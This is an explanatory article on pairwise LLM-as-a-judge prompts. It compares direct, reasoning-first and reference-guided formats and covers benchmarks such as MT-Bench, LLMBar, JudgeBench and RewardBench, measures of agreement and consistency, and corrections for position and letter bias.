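# Pairwise LLM-as-a-judge prompting: direct, reasoning-first and reference-guided formats and how they fail

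## What a pairwise judge does and how it is tested

A pairwise judge is a large language model that receives a question and two responses to it, called candidates, and states which is better. Its final choice, called the verdict, is the first candidate, the second or, where the prompt allows it, a tie. Developers use such judges because most open-ended questions have no answer key that a program could check responses against, and because human raters are slow and expensive.

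Much later work takes its procedures from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Candidate A comes from LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, and repeats three times, with small variations, that the money supply increases. Candidate B comes from Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, and has a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, receives both conversations in one prompt. It writes that A is repetitive and lacks clear examples, calls B relevant and accurate, and concludes that B is more helpful, which counts as a win for Vicuna.

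Few people would disagree with that choice, but GPT-4's explanation for it is weaker because it missed an error. Candidate B says that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they usually push them down. A verdict can be right even when the explanation is wrong, and most tests of judges check only the verdict.

### Why compare, and where the verdicts go

The main alternative is scoring, in which the judge sees one response and grades it. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls this pointwise judging. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons to compare responses instead. A judge that sees one response at a time may miss a subtle difference between two, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

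Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that ChatGPT missed differences between responses when it scored them one at a time. On a scale from 0 to 9, it gave both candidates the same score in 41% to 62% of pairs, depending on the prompt and the type of pair. With GPT-4, they found no significant difference between scoring and comparing, so the advantage of comparing depends on the judge.

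Pairwise comparison also has drawbacks. Comparing n models takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, which is 15 for six models and 1,225 for fifty, and each pairing needs a verdict on every question. A judge can also pick a winner when the responses are nearly equal in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average scores that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave to two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Both judges still picked winners when they compared the responses directly, and many of those verdicts were unstable.

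Pairwise verdicts can be used to rank models. The simplest method ranks them by their share of wins. A more careful method fits a Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each competitor a strength such that a model of strength a beats a model of strength b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). A gap of 1 gives the stronger model about a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed verdicts most probable, so two models that were never compared directly can still be ranked through shared opponents. *AISE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about academic literature, applied this method to verdicts on 173 pairs and checked the resulting scores against human preferences. The correlation was 0.81 with Gemini-3-Pro as judge and 0.74 with Qwen3-235B.

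Verdicts also serve as training data, with the winning response labelled "chosen" and the losing one "rejected". Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, explain how developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score. Training again uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If the chosen response scores c and the rejected one r, training minimises log(1 + e^(r − c)), which shrinks as c − r grows. Reinforcement learning then trains a chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Direct Preference Optimization skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. Either crowdworkers or a language model can choose between the responses. If a language model does, any bias it has, such as a preference for long answers, can pass into the chatbot.

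In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also mention using a judge to pick the best of several responses a model has produced to the same question.

### Three formats and a muddle of names

Prompts for pairwise judges come in three main formats. A direct-verdict prompt asks only for the choice. A reasoning-first prompt has the judge write either a comparison of the candidates (explanation-first) or its own answer to the question (solve-first) before it chooses. A reference-guided prompt supplies a reference answer for the judge to check the candidates against.

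The literature has no settled names for these, and the same label can stand for different prompts.

| Label | Source | What the judge writes | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Zheng and colleagues | A short comparison, then the verdict | Explanation-first |
| Chain-of-thought | Zheng and colleagues | Its own solution, a comparison, then the verdict | Solve-first |
| Vanilla | Zeng and colleagues | The choice alone | Direct verdict |
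| CoT (chain of thought) | Zeng and colleagues | A brief explanation, then the verdict | Explanation-first |
| Vanilla | Tan and colleagues | The choice alone | Direct verdict |
| Arena-Hard | Tan and colleagues | Its own answer, an analysis, then the verdict | Solve-first |

What Zeng and colleagues call chain of thought is therefore close to what Zheng and colleagues call the default. A reader who finds that chain of thought helped in one paper and hurt in another should first check what each paper compared it with. The label "direct" is also ambiguous, since some authors use it for any prompt without special instructions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds the label "Baseline" for a prompt that holds only the question and the two candidates, but this label doesn't specify what the judge outputs. In *LLJ Cards*, a documentation scheme for judge studies, Chehbouni, Medjdoub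 and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report the structure of the prompt, the model version and the configurations they tried, which would clear up most of the confusion.

### Test sets and gold labels

Researchers test a judge on pairs that already have a preferred choice, called the gold label. Gold labels come from human votes or from a check of which candidate is correct. Most of the evidence comes from four test sets.

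MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. Its labels are people's votes for the response they preferred.

LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs in which one candidate follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of them, the wrong candidate tends to look better on the surface. For example, when the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017, the right candidate is a single sentence about an independence referendum, and the wrong one is a long paragraph on Catalan culture and politics that never mentions the vote. Two experts independently labelled a sample of 80 pairs and agreed on 94% of them.

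JudgeBench has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one verified correct response and one that contains subtle errors. GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair, so a judge can infer little from style about which is correct.

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in its four main categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues built it for reward models, but researchers also use it to test LLM judges. Of the 456 pairs in its harder chat category, 419 come from LLMBar, so a judge's results on RewardBench and LLMBar are partly based on the same pairs.

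### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the verdict matches the gold label. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same candidate after the two candidates swap places in the prompt. A pair on which the verdict changes after the swap is called an order flip.

Benchmarks differ in how they score a verdict that flips when the two candidates are swapped. For LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues run every pair in both orders and average the results, so a flip earns half a point. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues give a flip no credit, but they count a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other as correct. A judge that always picks the first candidate therefore scores 50% on LLMBar and 0% on JudgeBench, while one that guesses at random in each order scores 50% and 25%. In 2024, GPT-4o with a direct verdict scored 50.9% on JudgeBench, which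 Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That is true compared with a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer in both orders, but 50.9% is about double the 25% expected from guessing separately in each order.

A judge can be highly consistent and still be wrong. On one LLMBar subset of 134 pairs, the open-weight model LLaMA-2-70B, giving direct verdicts, reached 87.3% consistency but only 19.0% accuracy. It changed its verdict on 17 pairs when the order of the candidates was swapped, and kept it on the other 117. Each pair with a changed verdict earns half a point, so 19.0% accuracy means the judge chose the right candidate in both orders on only 17 pairs and the wrong one in both orders on 100. In this subset, a stronger model had written the wrong candidate in answer to a similar but different instruction, and the judge mostly chose the better writing.

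Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, use two terms from measurement theory. Random error makes a measurement unreliable, meaning that repeated measurements disagree. Systematic error makes it invalid, meaning that they agree on something other than what the researcher wanted to measure. Swapping the candidates exposes a judge that favours one position, but not one that favours polish or length, because the swap doesn't change which candidate is more polished or longer. Zheng and colleagues found a mild case of reliability improving without validity. When they added sample judgments to the prompt, GPT-4 became more consistent, but its agreement with human votes stayed about the same.

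### Agreement with people

Where the labels are human votes, researchers usually report agreement, which is the chance that two judges, one picked at random from each of two types, give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. The best-known figures come from the MT-Bench study. Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 questions from six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Fifty-eight expert-level labelers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order.

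With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of first-turn votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. The common claim that a language model judges as well as a person is based on these figures. With ties counted, agreement falls to 66% and 63%, respectively.

Dropping ties raises agreement partly because it leaves two options instead of three, which increases chance agreement from 33% to 50%. It also removes pairs where one party votes for A and the other calls a tie, which the full tally counts as disagreements. The comparison between GPT-4 and humans shrinks from 1,343 votes to 859. If the agreement percentages are simple shares of these votes, dropping ties removed about 330 of some 460 disagreements but only about 155 of some 885 agreements. A GPT-4 verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie, so the reduced tally also leaves out every pair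 on which GPT-4 contradicted itself.

Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With the study's own chance levels, 66% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.49 and 85% becomes 0.70, so the smaller number of options explains only part of the rise.

Leaving out ties can also make unequal judges look alike. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with humans on 87%, 83% and 84% of non-tied votes. With ties counted, agreement fell to 64%, 54% and 53%. GPT-3.5 and Claude dropped further because they gave far fewer firm verdicts. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, still reports agreement between pairs of judge models both with ties (0.66 to 0.76) and without (0.82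 to 0.91), and compares it with the 63% and 81% from MT-Bench.

GPT-4 agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, and Zheng and colleagues use a small example to explain how this can happen. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people and scores 2/3 just by siding with the majority. A judge that votes B scores 1/3.

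A fairer comparison is therefore with the agreement between individual humans and the human majority, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the highest any judge could reach. On the first turn, this agreement was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 fell short of it by 5 points without ties and 15 points with them. The second-turn results weaken the popular claim further because, with ties counted, humans agreed with each other slightly more (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%).

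Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with humans on about 70% of non-tied votes when the models were closely matched and on nearly 100% when one was much stronger, so a test set with many weak opponents makes the judge look more reliable. When labelers who had voted against GPT-4 saw its explanation, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

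Judges have improved greatly since 2023, but MT-Bench results barely show it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports kappa for current and older judges on three of the test sets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |

The newer judges score far higher than GPT-4o when tested against verified answers, but nearly the same when tested against human votes. The most likely explanation is that people disagree with each other so often that a better judge has little room to score higher on their votes.

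*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined what such disagreement consists of by giving 50,013 response pairs to 21 judge models. The judges agreed with one another on which response was better 74.0% of the time, and on narrower questions, such as which response was clearer or more specific, 88.2% of the time. One pair of home-workout plans split 19 of the judges 8 to 11. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer rated the first more insightful. Their judgments of how the plans differed were much the same, but they gave those differences different weights. Gold labels also reflect such weightings. Longer responses tend to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K, two of the collections used in the study.

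## The parts of a pairwise judge prompt

The prompt is a developer's main way to influence how a judge weighs the differences between two responses. Many later prompts borrow from the one that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench in 2023.

### The MT-Bench template

The template begins by instructing the model to act as "an impartial judge" of two AI assistants' responses to a user's question and to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. It then lists six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The template does not define or rank them, so each judge model applies its own weights.

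The prompt next tells the judge to compare the responses in "a short explanation" before giving its verdict. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it, so the explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

Three instructions against bias follow. The judge should not let the order or length of the responses influence its decision, and it should not favour certain assistant names. Zheng and colleagues also tested for name bias by renaming the assistants. The length instruction fits poorly with the criteria of depth and detail, which usually take more words, so a judge that picks a longer response for its detail may break that instruction.

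The template also tells the judge to give its verdict as a letter in double square brackets, with A or B for the better assistant and C for a tie. The brackets let a program find the verdict even when the explanation mentions both assistants many times. Labelled slots for the question and the two candidate answers follow the instructions, and lines mark where each answer starts and ends.

For maths and reasoning questions, Zheng and colleagues wrote two other versions. Both cut the six criteria to two, correctness and helpfulness. In the solve-first version, the judge must solve the problem step by step, compare both candidates with its own answer, and correct any mistakes. The reference version adds a slot for a reference answer before the candidates, and the judge starts by comparing each candidate with it. The warnings and verdict codes stay the same. Because both versions change the criteria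 as well as the order of work, a gain over the default template could come from either change.

Researchers were still copying the three warnings in 2025. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) repeats them word for word and adds a stricter instruction about the brackets. The first line of its prompt mentions "a candidate response from a user", although the prompt contains two responses from AI assistants. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three sentences in two of its three pairwise prompts. The third, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, omits them and lists conciseness among its criteria. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a study of questions on which people have no consensus, also takes its judge prompts from Zheng and colleagues.

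*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends an explicit instruction to ignore the order of the responses. Its advice on length goes further than the 2023 sentence by recommending that judges penalise unnecessary content.

### Whether the warnings work

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice, producing 80 pairs of similar responses. Three judges compared each pair in both orders, using several versions of the prompt. The "short" version dropped the warnings and the request for an explanation.

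| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 65.0% | 46.2% | 23.8% |
| Short | 62.5% | 38.8% | 22.5% |
| Two scores | 51.2% | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Three examples | 77.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% |

*Consistency on the 80 pairs, from Zheng and colleagues.*

All three judges were less consistent with the short prompt, but the drop was only two of 80 pairs for GPT-4, six for GPT-3.5 and one for Claude-v1. The test also removed the explanation and the warnings together, so it cannot show the effect of each, and the two effects may have been opposite. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how much judgments changed when the candidates swapped places, with and without written reasoning. Without reasoning, the mean squared difference always fell, even where the mean absolute difference rose. Squaring gives large differences more weight,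 so dropping the reasoning made extreme position bias rarer. Removing the explanation in the 2023 test could therefore have hidden some of the harm from removing the warnings.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They gave three recent models a standard prompt and then a prompt with a detailed warning about one bias. The warning about position, for instance, explains that the order carries no information about quality, and tells a judge that leans towards the first output "by default" to reconsider. Both prompts forbid any explanation, so they don't differ in whether they ask for one. The team tested each type of bias on 500 items.

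| Bias in the warning | Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Consistency | 87.4% → 85.6% | 80.0% → 83.9% | 83.7% → 86.4% |
| Length | Accuracy | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Formatting | Accuracy | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |
| Authority | Accuracy | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |

*Results with the standard prompt, then with the specific warning, from Yin and colleagues.*

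The warning about length had almost no effect, even on Gemma, which had the most room to improve. The warning about position helped two judges by 3 to 4 points and hurt the third by about 2. Across the seven biases and three judges tested, 13 results rose, seven fell and one stayed the same, though Yin and colleagues describe the improvements from warnings as consistent.

Two features of the prompts limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The standard prompt already includes a general instruction to avoid "any potential bias", so the test measures what a specific warning adds to a general one. The prompt with the position warning also replaces a rule about factual correctness with rules about following the instruction, similar to those Zeng and colleagues added for LLMBar. Some of the change in consistency may come from those rules.

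Only the warning about authority brought large gains for all three judges. In that test, a language model had added fake citations to the wrong candidate, such as a 2021 paper "documenting" that phones die when they charge past 100%. The warning states that fake citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct. It may have helped by giving the judge something concrete to discount. But the candidate with citations was wrong in every pair, so a judge that held citations against a response would also have scored higher.

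Asking the judge to review its verdict worked better against length bias. The judge reads its first verdict and a description of the bias, reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict, and then decides again. Gemma's accuracy on the length test rose from 76.4% to 91.6%, and Claude's from 94.0% to 98.6%. Reasoning alone doesn't account for Claude's gain, because Claude reached only 94.8% when the review prompt referred to "any systematic bias" without naming length. The method is less dependable against position bias, where gpt-oss-120b's consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. It also needs two more model calls per verdict.

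### Scores and worked examples

The "two scores" prompt in the 2023 test had the judge score each candidate instead of naming a winner. This made GPT-3.5 more consistent and the other two judges less consistent, with the largest drop for GPT-4. A prompt that suits one model can therefore harm another. JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark, measures how much verdicts vary between prompts with the same meaning. Radharapu and colleagues use a two-score prompt for their Qwen judges, with a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and treat the candidate with the higher score as the winner.

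The three-example prompt shows the judge three finished judgments written by GPT-4: a win for A, a win for B and a tie. The examples made every judge more consistent, and Claude-v1 improved most. With GPT-3.5, however, they mainly shifted the bias from the first position to the second. Under the default prompt, it favoured the first position on 50.0% of pairs and the second on 1.2%. With the examples, the figures were 16.2% and 28.7%.

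Adding examples to the prompt made it cost four times as much to run and brought GPT-4 no closer to human votes, so Zheng and colleagues kept the version without them. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found a similar gap between consistency and agreement with people. Teachers chose which of two texts students would find easier to understand, and language models judged the same kind of pair. The models' consistency did not indicate how well their rankings matched the teachers'.

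### Ties and the list of verdicts

A tie option lets the judge avoid picking a winner when it finds no difference between the responses. The 2023 judges always called a tie on identical ones. When the responses were merely similar, the option did not prevent position bias, and Claude-v1 still favoured the first position on 75.0% of the 80 pairs.

The voting page for MT-Bench's human judges repeated most of the GPT-4 judge's template, including the warnings against bias, but also asked them to use the tie button "sparsely", an instruction GPT-4 did not get. People and GPT-4 may therefore have had different thresholds for calling a tie, which would lower their agreement whenever the count includes ties.

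Many studies also record a tie when the judge picks different winners in the two orders. The label then covers both pairs the judge finds equal and pairs on which it contradicts itself. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that, under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 with a minimal prompt ended up with ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs. With a prompt that required scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning, it contradicted itself less often, and ties fell to 12.5%. Its agreement with human votes rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

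On LLMBar, where one candidate is always better, the same rule lowered accuracy for all five judges that Soumik tested. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.5% to 76.0%. Much of the drop comes from how ties are scored. When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the candidates, a single-order test marks it correct about half the time, but the rule turns it into a tie, which gets no credit.

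Ties also cause contradictions in rankings. If X ties with Y, and Y ties with Z, then X should tie with Z, but a judge may still pick a winner between X and Z. Wang and colleagues found that most of the contradictions in their tests were of this kind, and fewer were cycles in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. They removed many ties by using the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict code. Suppose a judge gives X 60%, Y 30% and a tie 10% when X comes first, and X 40%, Y 50% and a tie 10% when Y comes first. The usual rule records a tie because the winner changed. Adding the probabilities from both orders gives X 100, Y 80 and a tie 20, so X wins.

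With GPT-4o as judge, this method cut the share of four-response sets containing a contradiction from 11.7% to 2.8%. Part of the drop comes simply from having fewer ties, which leaves fewer chances to break the rule about ties. Accuracy improved less, from 78.7% to 81.5%.

Other prompts change the list of verdicts. One of Radharapu and colleagues' prompts has no tie, so the judge must name a winner even between equal responses. Another has five options, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better, with a tie in the middle. *Language Model Council* (2024) tested both coarse and fine lists. Because more options create more ways for a verdict to change, it counts a verdict as consistent if it still favors the same response, even if it moves from "much better" to "slightly better".

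The order of the list may matter too, though the closest evidence comes from scoring single responses. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had judges choose from a list of five described scores, and rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position (27.8%) over the last (16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for both.

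If pairwise judges favour the verdict code listed first in the prompt, the usual tests would mistake this for position bias. The MT-Bench template lists the first candidate's code first, and swapping the candidates doesn't change the order of the codes, so such a judge would favour whichever candidate is shown first. Reversing the order of the codes while keeping the candidates in place would distinguish the two biases.

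### Verdicts that a program cannot read

A verdict is useful at scale only if a program can extract it. When Vicuna-13B, a small model, served as the judge, it often left out the bracketed letter and wrote a sentence such as "Answer A is better than answer B" instead. Its output could not be parsed for 22.5% of pairs with the default prompt, and for 78.8% when the prompt asked for two scores. GPT-4 had no such errors, and GPT-3.5 had them on 2.5% of pairs with the default prompt.

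Unreadable outputs also lower consistency, because a pair without a readable verdict cannot count as consistent. Vicuna's outputs were unreadable for 78.8% of pairs, so its consistency could have been at most 21.2%, and it was 11.2%. Zheng and colleagues solved the format problem by training Vicuna on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes to choose one of three labels without writing any text. The format errors disappeared and consistency rose to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's with the default prompt.

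Newer studies mostly use stricter formats. Soumik had the Gemini judges return their verdicts in JSON, which programs can read reliably, and extracted JSON from the free text of the other judges. Wang and colleagues warn that small models may still fail to give a valid verdict. Researchers can then drop the pair, ask again or count a tie, and each choice can change the result. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how they turn a judge's output into a final score.

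### Conversations with two turns

A judge of the second turn in MT-Bench has to read two questions and four responses. Zheng and colleagues first split the turns into two prompts, but GPT-4 had trouble finding what each assistant had said earlier.

In their example, the user asks for five ideas for turning famous artworks into interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and A correctly wrote a plan for it. Assistant B's second example was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 judged both assistants against B's list, concluded that A had planned the wrong exhibit, and chose B.

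The fix was to put both full conversations in one prompt, each in its own marked block, with the user's conversation with A first and the one with B second. A phrase like "your second example" then appears in the same block as the list it refers to. Zheng and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the confusion, but they give no error rates for either design.

They also write that they told the judge to focus on the second question. The two-turn pairwise template in their appendix doesn't include this instruction, although their two-turn scoring template does. A judge given the printed pairwise template may therefore weigh both turns.

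## Direct verdicts

The judge's whole answer to a direct-verdict prompt can be a single token, the word or part of a word that a language model writes at each step. Before writing a token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including the verdict codes. A program can turn the probabilities of the verdict codes into a result in two ways.

### The likeliest token and the average

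Let p(v) be the probability of verdict v, rescaled so that the allowed verdicts add up to 1. The simplest rule takes the likeliest verdict:

verdict = the v with the highest p(v)

The alternative gives each verdict a value s(v), with 1 for A, 0 for a tie and −1 for B, and averages the values:

average = Σ s(v) · p(v) = p(A) − p(B)

A positive average favours A, a negative one favours B, and the size shows how strongly.

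Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.40 to A, 0.35 to B and 0.25 to a tie. The first rule returns A, as it would if A had 0.95. The average is 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, which shows that the judge was nearly undecided.

With these three verdicts, the two rules never give opposite winners, because A can be the most likely verdict only if p(A) is greater than p(B). They can still differ when a tie is most likely. If A has probability 0.35, B 0.25 and the tie 0.40, the first rule gives a tie, while the average favors A by 0.10. With a longer list of verdicts, the rules can give opposite winners. If "A slightly better" has probability 0.40, "B much better" 0.35 and a tie 0.25, A wins under the first rule. But if "A slightly better" is worth 1 and "B much better" is worth −2, the average is −0.30 and B wins.

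*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the rules on RewardBench and on the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs where the human voters were unanimous. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These cases include prompts with and without written reasoning, as well as scoring one response at a time, where many of the largest gains occurred. The results were more mixed for pairwise direct verdicts alone.

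| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7% → 90.5% | 85.6% → 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% → 68.6% | 63.0% → 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.8% → 59.1% | 51.5% → 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 48.2% → 48.8% | 43.0% → 33.4% |

*Accuracy of pairwise direct verdicts with the likeliest token, then with the average.*

These prompts allowed only two verdicts, A or B, so both rules pick the same winner on any single prompt. Their results differed because each judge saw every pair in both orders. The likeliest-token rule counted opposite verdicts as a tie, worth half a point, while the average added up the probabilities from both orders before choosing, as in TrustJudge. In a related test with Llama, which used three verdicts and written reasoning, the likeliest-token rule's score on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when the researchers combined the probabilities first. The average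 scored 73.2%. Most of the pairwise gain therefore comes from combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict.

Averaging can recover only information that is already in the probabilities. Prometheus got worse on MT-Bench because its probabilities tended to be higher for the wrong response, so it lost the half points it had received for contradictory verdicts.

Offering fewer possible verdicts also worked better. With direct verdicts and averaging, Llama scored 68.6% on RewardBench with two options, 66.3% with three and 58.5% with five.

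### A preference for a letter

A model may give the letter A extra probability regardless of which answer it labels. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied this bias in 20 models on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They gave LLaMA-30B 1,000 questions, with the correct answer under each of the four letters 250 times. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On a full test, moving every correct answer to A raised the model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2%.

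In a normal prompt, A always labels the first option, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Shuffling the letters so that any letter could label any position separated the two, and GPT-3.5's bias hardly changed. When the letters were removed and the model had to write out its chosen option, the spread in its success rates across the four answer positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0, so most of its bias was towards particular letters. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B, still favoured certain positions without the letters.

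Removing the letters usually made the models less accurate, so the team developed a correction called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to two factors multiplied together, the model's liking for the letter and its belief in the content behind it:

p(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content)

PriDe estimates the prior on a small sample of questions, often 5%, and needs no gold labels. For a pair, the judge sees the two responses once under each assignment of letters. Each response then contributes equally to A and to B, so the content cancels when the program averages the logarithms of each letter's probability. What remains is the prior. The program divides it out of every later verdict:

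corrected p(response) ∝ p(letter) / prior(letter)

Suppose the judge gives the letter A a probability of 0.80 when it labels response X and 0.60 when it labels response Y. The prior for A is proportional to √(0.80 × 0.60), or 0.69, and the prior for B to √(0.20 × 0.40), or 0.28. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.71 and 0.29. If the judge later gives A 0.60 and B 0.40 on a new pair, dividing by the priors and rescaling gives 0.38 and 0.62, so B wins. The priors also include any preference for the first or second position, because each letter always appears in the same position.

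The multiplication is a strong assumption, since a letter may attract more probability on hard pairs than on easy ones. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, replaced it with a curve g that converts the observed probability of A into a corrected one. The program fits the curve from three versions of each pair. Let s0 be the probability of A in the original prompt, s1 the probability after the responses trade places but keep their letters, and s2 the probability after they trade letters. An unbiased judge would satisfy g(s0) = g(s1) and g(s0) + g(s2) = 1. The program therefore looks for the curve that minimises the sum over all pairs of

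[g(s0) + g(s2) − 1]² + [g(s0) − g(s1)]² − 0.5 · [g(s0) − g(s2)]²

The last term is there because a curve that returned 0.5 for everything would satisfy both conditions perfectly but be useless. The curve also must not fall as the observed probability rises. Like PriDe, the method uses no gold labels.

| Judge | No correction | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
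| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

*Agreement (kappa) of a judge with itself when letters and places change, averaged over three test sets, from Li, Chu and colleagues.*

The PriDe and CalibraEval corrections both helped the weaker judges but had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Accuracy changed less than consistency. On RewardBench, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 66.4% with PriDe and to 67.1% with CalibraEval.

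PriDe did less well in a later comparison. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (Li, Peng and Xu, 2026) tested two 8B judges on four benchmarks, and PriDe was less accurate than plain direct judging in five of the eight combinations. The plain method already ran each pair in both orders, which probably left little letter preference to remove. In the same tests, CalibraEval raised the two judges' accuracy on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences, from 60.1% to 87.3% and from 56.8% to 92.5%. These gains look too large for a method that only rescales probabilities, and CalibraEval's original tests on three judges found gains of under 4 points.

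### JEV: confidence and escalation

A judge's probabilities can also show which verdicts need a second opinion. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for every allowed label and writes no text. They compared it with fourteen language models and two reward models. The language models also had to give a verdict and a probability for each label without a rationale, but they wrote the probabilities as numbers in their output. Most of the recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra, also reasoned briefly in thinking mode before answering, so forbidding an explanation doesn't guarantee a judgment without reasoning.

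The study measures the judge's confidence as the probability of the label it chose. On 4,850 items (1,850 response pairs and 3,000 checks of an answer against evidence), JEV's accuracy rose steeply with its confidence.

| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV correct | GPT-6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| 0.9 or more | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |

JEV was right on 55.1% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 97.8% of the items where its confidence was 1.

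A standard measure of a confidence signal is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means the signal is uninformative. JEV's confidence scored 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.75 on JudgeBench. GPT-6's stated confidence scored 0.89 and 0.91, so it distinguished correct from wrong verdicts better than JEV's did on JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder. JEV's score was 0.84 on pairs with matching styles and 0.76 when the wrong response was more elaborately written. When JEV looked for false claims in general prose without any evidence to check, its score was 0.50, although its confidence still averaged 0.91.

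The probabilities also depend on how the developer words the question. Changing a question to JEV from a choice between two labels to a yes-or-no question about one of them changed the probability by 0.055 on average. A threshold set for one wording may not suit another.

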